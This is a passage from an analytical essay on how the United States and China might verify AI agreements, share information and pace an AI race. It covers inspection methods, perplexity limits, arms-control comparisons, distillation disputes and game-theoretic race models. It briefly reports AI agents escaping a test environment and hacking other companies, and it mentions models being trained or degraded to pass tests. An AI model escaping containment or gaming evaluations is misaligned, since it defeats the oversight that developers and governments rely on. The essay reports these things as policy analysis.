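The rival needs a detection chance above 60%, so it will insist on at least re-running samples. The host will not give up more than the 10 it gains from the agreement, so it will offer only power and network records. No row of the table satisfies both, so the two states race, although each would prefer an agreement that both kept.

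If the penalty for being caught were 45 instead of 20, a 40% chance of detection would deter the host, so the power and network records would be enough. Accountability can therefore partly replace access, if the penalty is credible.

The prospect of a decisive lead makes cheating harder to deter. If the secret run were worth 380 and the penalty were still 20, inspectors would need a 95% chance of detecting it, which even full access would not give them.

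Better monitoring technology may not solve the problem either. Suppose new software for analyzing power and network records raises the chance of detection to 65%, but also lets the rival work out more of the host's secrets from the same records, raising the harm to the host from 8 to 12. The rival would now be satisfied, but the host would refuse. Daley fears this will happen with AI, because the systems that spot a forbidden run can also deduce a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking data. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records a few years later, with better tools.

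### Checks that reveal only an answer

One reply is that inspectors can check data without seeing it. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes methods that let a host run an agreed program on its secret data and show a rival only the result. The rival can still confirm that the right program ran on the right data. A human inspector inside a data centre will notice and remember things unrelated to the agreement, but a program can keep and transmit only what the check requires, and both sides can read it beforehand to make sure.

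For the most sensitive work, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both states oversee. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. As the host's chips work, they produce cryptographic commitments, which are like fingerprints: they identify a set of data without revealing it.
2. The host later brings the data to the neutral data centre, where computers check that the fingerprints match. If they do, the host has not swapped the data.
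3. The rival's test runs on the data inside the centre.
4. The rival receives only the answer, for example that no training run exceeded the limit.

The rival's test may have to stay secret as well. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might contain dangerous knowledge. A host that knew the questions could also train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

If this procedure cut the cost of re-running samples in the example above from 15 to 5 and left the detection chance at 70%, both states could accept the agreement.

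Parts of this already work. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a check in which they inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. The check used a class of technology that includes confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip is using it. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use this approach widely today. But the three organisations were willing partners, and Harack warns that confidential computing was not designed to withstand determined attacks by the United States or China.

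The neutral data centre is still a proposal. Both governments would have to trust its chips, and either might suspect that the manufacturer had built in a secret way to read them. Baker and colleagues list detecting such hidden flaws as a research problem, and Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The method also covers only the chips that produce the fingerprints, so it would miss a hidden data centre.

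Even yes-or-no answers can give secrets away. If a rival could ask whether a secret number is above a threshold, and choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow the number to about a thousandth of its possible range. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, but a long series of answers might still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley therefore proposes that experts measure how much each check reveals when a rival repeats it and combines the results with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone can do so for a whole inspection system against a hostile state.

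### What to measure

Even a perfect check is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues note that a state might prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation without showing whether the model is dangerous. Computation is relatively easy to check, but better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount, and some models improve when they spend longer on a question, without a new training run.

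OpenAI proposed another yardstick in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommended that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it typically gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. More exactly, perplexity is e^L, where the loss L is the average of −ln p over a text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

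Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, backed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without a checker or a penalty, others would have little reason to believe a promise to respect the limit.

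The measure has support outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it a natural one to build limits around (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI published its own scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

On 4 December Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offering to work on shared measures. This slightly supports the step-by-step view, since one rival's disclosure prompted another's within two weeks. But both companies are American, and an outsider cannot easily confirm either set of figures.

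Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also objected to using perplexity alone. Perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the second main stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

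Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. They might also shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers did not intend.

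In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less if developers responded by putting more effort into the second stage.

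Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The model that cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, and the one that cuts it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, though the two sides would still have to agree on a test text that neither had used in training.

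Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what a rival government fears but harder to check. The judgements below are rough.

| Measure | Link to what a rival fears | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Weak, and weaker as algorithms improve | Best, because chips and power supplies are physical |
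| Perplexity | Partial, because it leaves out reinforcement learning | Moderate. Inspectors need the model and an agreed text, and a developer can worsen the score on purpose |
| Ability after training, including evasion of monitoring | Strong | Difficult. Inspectors need good tests and a model that does its best on them |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Strong | Hardest, because the evidence is inside the company |

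For rivals that expect cheating, computation is probably the best measure to start with, even though it is the least direct. A company that wants to cooperate can usefully publish its model's perplexity, but a government could cheat by submitting a model deliberately made to score poorly, and a neutral data centre would confirm the score as accurate.

### How much certainty is enough

Every verification method leaves some chance of undetected cheating, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. Inspections were sometimes needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have given inspectors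 opportunities to spy. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit any uncertainty that verification leaves. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Critics of a complete test ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, for example about what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. A stricter standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

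*Trust but Quantify*, an Uppsala University study from a research event in April 2026, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how strictly states checked each other (Wan, Miars and colleagues). The score combines the number of checking methods, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover.

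| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet medium-range missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
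| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. But risk does not explain the low score of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members never agreed on a verification protocol. Wan and colleagues give more weight to politics, arguing that because the United States and the Soviet Union had similar weapons, each had as much reason and power as the other to insist on strict checks.

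The Iran agreement fits this explanation badly, because several powers negotiated it and only Iran opened its nuclear sites to inspection. The scores are also rough, because the researchers produced the study in a two-day workshop and chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to depth of access and number of methods. The broad gap between the US–Soviet missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention would probably remain under other weights, but small differences between scores might not.

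The comparison is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, which both have large AI industries to protect and inspect. It is less encouraging for a worldwide agreement, because agreements with many members tended to have weaker checks. Strict checks also did not make agreements last. The United States withdrew from the Iran agreement, and New START ended without a renewal. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely mostly on reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events, rather than deep access to models and training data.

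### Developing the tools before an agreement

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller AI companies published an open letter asking governments to prepare. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Pachocki and Kaplan both signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies.

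The signatories' letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. One of their main worries was that AI systems whose aims differed from what their developers intended might take over much of the work of building their successors. They also had a recent incident in mind. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

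In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz describes the letter's central request as one for mechanisms that would make later coordination possible. The request does not call for an immediate slowdown or mention verification by name. But verification is an obvious candidate, because a company or country that slows down will want to know whether its competitors have done the same. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* makes this connection explicitly. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it would benefit if governments agreed.

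Amodo suggests starting with narrow claims, such as that certain chips are only running finished models, or that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests. The firm is building a pilot system that reads the network traffic on a rack of AI servers and re-runs their work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing similar methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Such tests are especially valuable because a method that works with an honest operator may fail against one that wants to cheat.

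An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process and recommends short rounds of joint testing, which scientists and companies could begin unofficially before their governments agree on anything.

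## The case that openness about AI research is risky or beside the point

Each side learns something about the other's data centres even from a joint test of inspection equipment, and sceptics of openness think AI rivals should avoid revealing such information. Some expect disclosure to do harm by helping a rival catch up or spreading dangerous knowledge. Others expect it to achieve little, because a state chooses what to reveal and, in their view, rivals show restraint only when they face someone stronger.

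### Copying a model through its answers

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They made the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

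To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, such as programming tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't have to see the original model's code or training data. Answers that include the original model's reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around geographic restrictions through resellers known as transfer stations, and spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would notice the pattern. The agencies believe this made Chinese models quicker and cheaper to develop, and that it threatens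 America's technological lead.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the allegations in detail but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

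The advisory accepts that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is about how the Chinese companies gained access. Neither ministry's reported reply addressed the alleged resellers. But the advisory dates DeepSeek's R1 model to early 2025, yet lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, among the models DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and another model. Later versions of the DeepSeek models may explain the discrepancy.

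Even if every allegation is true, the Chinese companies learned from products that American companies sell. Keeping research papers or chip counts secret would not have stopped them. The agencies accordingly advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other.

A sceptic could reply that if outsiders can copy so much from answers alone, inspectors with closer access could take more. How much they could take depends on the kind of access. A notice that a training run will start in March gives them no answers to copy. They could copy answers from a joint safety test of an unreleased model, but a test of 5,000 questions would yield far less than the millions of exchanges in the advisory. The copying dispute is therefore a good reason to withhold methods and to limit how often a rival can question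 a model, but not to hide how many chips a country has.

### Results that are dangerous in themselves

Some research could do harm even if no rival used it to build a better model. Encryption is the clearest recent case. Systems such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect information on the internet by relying on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. According to Segal's *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, quantum computers may be able to break these systems within five to ten years. Governments and companies have therefore developed replacements, known as post-quantum encryption, but many organisations have put off the expensive work of installing them.

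AI may leave them less time. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

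The American government may have wanted to go further. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and added that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so what the agency asked for is uncertain.

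The officials' reported fear is reasonable whatever the NSA asked for. A description of a mathematical weakness may be most of what an attacker needs. Nobody can withdraw the description once it is public, and the vulnerable systems may stay in use for years. Other countries' code-breakers can learn that a search is worth the effort just from the announcement that a weakness exists. This may be why the companies withheld the dates, which could help a rival estimate how long such a search takes.

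Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts part of this argument. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. Encryption has become strong largely because researchers have openly tried to break it for decades, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, though the argument does not depend on that interest.

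There is some evidence that other countries can do similar work. Researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Nobody yet relied on these proposals, and some of the flaws may have been much easier to find than a weakness in RSA. A model from Z.AI, one of the six companies that the American agencies accused of copying, contributed to 56 of the 63 discoveries. If the accusation is right, American models may have helped to create the Chinese ability.

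Researchers have published some such results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new encryption and could discard weak candidates, provided that AI did not solve all the hard problems on which encryption could be based (quoted in Willison, 2026).

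| Discovery in 2026 | What it threatens | What the discoverers made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and shortened AES (July) | No system in use | A description of the attacks |
| Anthropic's results on lattices, a mathematical basis of much post-quantum encryption (November) | No system in practice, since an attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources | The mathematical findings |
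| Flaws that Chinese models helped to find in proposed Chinese standards (November) | Proposals still in testing | A report on the flaws |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate findings (December) | Some encryption in use | The existence of the weaknesses, without the methods |

The discoverers published when nobody could yet do much damage with the result, and withheld the methods when someone could. Two rival states could each follow this practice without trusting the other. It would leave most research open but withhold the findings a rival most wants to know about.

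### Disclosing some things and hiding others

A state can mislead its rival without lying, by choosing which truths to tell, a risk that Puscas acknowledges even while supporting confidence-building measures.

Suppose a state has ten large data centres and declares only the eight that serve ordinary businesses. The rival's satellites confirm all eight. If the rival knows that there are ten, it will notice the omission and may assume the worst about the other two. If it doesn't know, each confirmation will make it more confident, wrongly, that the list is complete. Evidence that a list is complete can therefore be more useful than extra detail about its entries.

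A single number can mislead in a similar way. DeepSeek said publicly that training its model cost $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data the company allegedly obtained through distillation. If they are right, a foreign government that relied on the figure would have badly underestimated the cost of building such a model.

The joint statement on cryptography was also selective, for defensible reasons. A Chinese official who read it would learn that two American companies had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet and had reported them to the American government. That government includes the NSA, which has a large code-breaking operation. The official could not tell from the statement whether the NSA was using the weaknesses against China, and would be unwise to rule it out.

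The main drawback of secrecy is that people fill the gaps with guesses, often bad ones. American officials said explicitly in their warning on encryption that the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. Even so, as Segal recounts, Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were no longer secure, and the price of bitcoin fell. Segal blames AI hype and social media for much of the alarm, so fuller disclosure might not have prevented it. Intelligence agencies are less prone to panic than bitcoin traders, but part of their job is to consider the worst case.

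Secrecy can also hide reassuring facts. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, a Chinese analyst who relied on public documents would underestimate the government's control over American companies. Washington could correct this impression without publishing anything about how the models work. But Beijing might not believe it, and might suspect that the NSA was examining the models in order to use them.

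### Restraint from strength

Some sceptics think that exchanging information has little to do with restraint. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance". Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in discussing limits on AI to the American lead, and doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. Bessent said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world.

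On this view, a state that wants its rival to be careful should stay ahead of it. The leading state can offer access to its technology or threaten to withhold it, and the weaker state has to take the offer seriously. The leading state also loses less if the weaker one breaks an agreement. Sharing information would be a mistake if it narrowed the lead that made the rival willing to negotiate.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei shares the concern about the lead but still favors restraint. Lim and Kok reported that in a September essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

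Bessent's explanation fits the fact that the weaker side came to the talks, but it does not explain why the stronger side did. He suggested that China would have no reason to talk if it were ahead, and by that logic the United States had no reason to talk either. Yet in September he announced that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. A shared danger explains the behaviour of both governments better, since being ahead of China does not protect the United States from criminals and terrorists who use AI. At the May summit, the two sides discussed how to keep such groups from exploiting models like Mythos, which Anthropic had released in April and which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack.

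Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly argues that the proposed notification system requires the two countries to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects substantive progress only after trust has grown. Both may be right, since Chen was thinking partly of harder topics such as distillation and AI weapons.

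Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, makes a more modest sceptical argument. Harjani thinks a notification system is easily achievable, but told Lim and Kok that it would do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage and the security concerns would remain. This seems right, and openness probably won't end the race, but Harjani's argument is compatible with using it to reduce false alarms.

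A policy of relying on strength is also difficult to maintain, because a government that sells its rival the means to catch up cannot rely on its lead for long, however little it discloses. While Bessent was stressing the American lead, Lawder reported that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, which were a matter for the commerce department.

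### Why the weaker side keeps secrets

If the argument from strength is right, the weaker state has good reasons to avoid openness. Suppose Washington believes that Chinese models are six months behind. If Beijing shows that the gap is really a year, it will have less influence over the rules. If it shows that the gap is only three months, Washington may tighten its controls on chip exports. Beijing can lose either way, so it may prefer to keep Washington uncertain.

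Beijing's stated concerns are consistent with this. According to Lim and Kok, it has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and Chen says Beijing regards America's wish to widen the gap as the main problem. A Chinese official who believes this will respond to any request for information by asking how Washington could use the answer to slow China down.

Jeannette Chu, a former diplomat who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, gave that official some grounds for suspicion in July 2026. Chow reported that, at an event in San Francisco, Chu argued that talks let Washington see where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and what has succeeded or failed. Chu said that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

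Chu's remarks answer American hawks, who might otherwise see talks as a concession. A government that expects the worst of its rival should want to know more about it, and Chu calls the talks a matter of self-preservation. But the remarks also confirm the weaker side's fear that a seemingly harmless conversation about safety will reveal what to attack. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control, and here it arises before anyone has proposed an inspection. If China admitted that its laboratories depended on one foreign component, for example, American officials would know which export to block.

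The weaker side does share some things, though. China's commerce ministry points out that companies anywhere can use Chinese open-source models, and in September China published 119 proposals for new encryption standards so that researchers worldwide could test them. China gains foreign users from the open models and free testing from the published proposals. It would gain much less from publishing a list of its chip shortages. The weaker state is therefore likely to be open about finished products and proposed standards, but closed about how much computing power it has and the faults in its best systems, which are among the things a worried rival most wants to know.

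### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

The American agencies claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. That claim would be wrong if American companies blocked distillation and Chinese models kept improving just as fast. The case against sharing other kinds of information would need separate evidence, such as a rival catching up faster after a company disclosed its computing power or safety results.

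The value of keeping a dangerous discovery secret depends on how long the secrecy lasts compared with how long defenders need. VandeHei dates the private discussions about encryption to the summer of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Secrecy therefore has to hold for about a year to protect these two companies, and longer to protect organisations that move more slowly. If a Chinese laboratory independently found the same weaknesses within six months, withholding the methods would have helped much less than officials hoped. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, although both had unusually strong models.

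Selective disclosure would be less worrying if states volunteered damaging facts about themselves and later evidence showed they had omitted nothing important. OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had hacked other companies is only weak evidence of candour, since the victims could have reported the attacks themselves. A government would provide much better evidence by reporting a failure that nobody else could have detected.

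Bessent's claim may be tested fairly soon, because analysts think China is only slightly behind. If China caught up and then lost interest in talking, Bessent would look right. If it kept talking, or shared more information than it does now, the American lead could not have been the main reason for its interest. The agreements the two governments reached in September and November 2026 cannot settle this, because the United States was still ahead then.

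## Whether knowing more about a rival slows a race

A government deciding what to disclose needs to guess how its rival will react, but there are few clear cases of AI developers changing pace because of something they learned about each other. Game theorists have studied the question with mathematical models. In most of these models, a developer can go faster by taking less care, and a disaster caused by any developer harms everyone. Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in some models and helps end it in others, depending mainly on what the developers learn and whether they can still respond to it.

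### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

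When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap Δ between the best two. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can catch up by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to challenge as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep a 60% chance of avoiding disaster if the gap is 0.3, but only a 20% chance if the gap is 0.1.

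The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is always safest here, but companies that constantly test their own models can't realistically remain ignorant, so the last two columns are more relevant to disclosure. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are close in capability. This is why making capabilities public does harm in the second and fourth rows. It helps in the third row, where the teams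 care less about losing and differ less in capability.

These results depend on the assumption that the higher score always wins. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a small cut in safety will put it ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In the table, with μ at 2 and e at 1, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If openness also halved the teams' enmity, the risk would instead fall to 23%. But the model treats enmity as fixed, so governments cannot use it to predict whether openness would have this effect.

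Enmity could also fall if the winner promises to share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a pledge to give away part of the prize. Giving half of it to causes that every team valued as highly as its own success would have the same effect on safety as halving enmity. The paper also found that teams rarely wanted to abandon the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, so disclosing capabilities need not undo an earlier agreement.

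### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to two states. State i's performance kᵢ is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of winning is

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the better performer finishes first. If one state leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. Armstrong's model is the extreme case where m is infinite.

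Publishing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart in capability, but it leads states that turn out to be close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. When luck matters a lot, a state that learns it is slightly behind gains little from a small cut in safety, so learning this is less dangerous.

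Whether to publish capabilities therefore depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If developers can reach much more powerful AI mainly by scaling up known methods, publishing capabilities may well do harm in the frontier AI race.

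The American atomic bomb project illustrates how not knowing a rival's progress can keep a race going. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

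*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about advanced AI. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy it for a long time, the leader can act like a monopolist and put safety first. But this offers little reassurance to a leader whose rival is a few months behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, whereas a very hostile one that is close to the leader cuts corners. Analysts think China is only slightly behind the United States, so precise information about the gap seems more likely to raise alarm than to reduce it.

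A leader could also change the laggard's incentives by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

### Seeing a rival stop

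Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* makes only one choice, so none can respond to a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can watch each other during the race. Both advance their technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever can occur at hazard rate λ. Once both stop, the danger disappears and they keep earning.

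If a firm advances a little further, all its future profits grow slightly, but it also risks losing them all. When the firms are level, stopping is worthwhile once the proportional gain is no greater than the hazard:

∂ log(profit) / ∂(own technology) ≤ λ.

This assumes that the rival stops too. If the rival carried on, the danger would remain, and a firm that stopped would give up profit for nothing. Observation solves this problem because, when the condition first holds, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and then do best by stopping too.

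As an example, suppose that a firm's yearly profit is

(1 + own technology)^0.5 × (1 + rival's technology)^−0.25,

with technology measured in years of development, and that the hazard is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per year. The proportional gain from a further year is 0.5/(1 + t). At t = 3 this is 12.5%, so both firms continue. At t = 4 it is 10%, equal to the hazard, and both stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race cannot end before the date at which a firm with a backward rival would stop. In this example that is also t = 4, so there is no other outcome.

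If the firms can observe each other, they stop racing at t = 4, which is late because each ignores the harm that its progress does to the other, 0.25/(1 + t) per year. If they could sign a binding agreement, they would subtract this harm from the gain and stop when 0.25/(1 + t) equals 0.1, at t = 1.5. The chance of disaster would then be about 14% instead of 33%. Full transparency therefore makes the race much safer than one that never ends, but it cannot replace an agreement.

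### What delay does

News of a stop may take time to arrive. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm detects its rival's stop at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until its rival detects the stop, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger. The table continues the example from t = 4 and shows what each course is worth to a firm, in years of current profit, if the firms discount future profit by 10% a year.

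| Course of events | Average delay of two years | Average delay of five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Neither ever stops | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Even with a two-year delay, each firm does better by stopping first than by racing forever, but it would rather the other stopped first. Both may therefore keep racing past t = 4, each waiting for the other to stop. With a five-week delay, a firm gains almost nothing by waiting.

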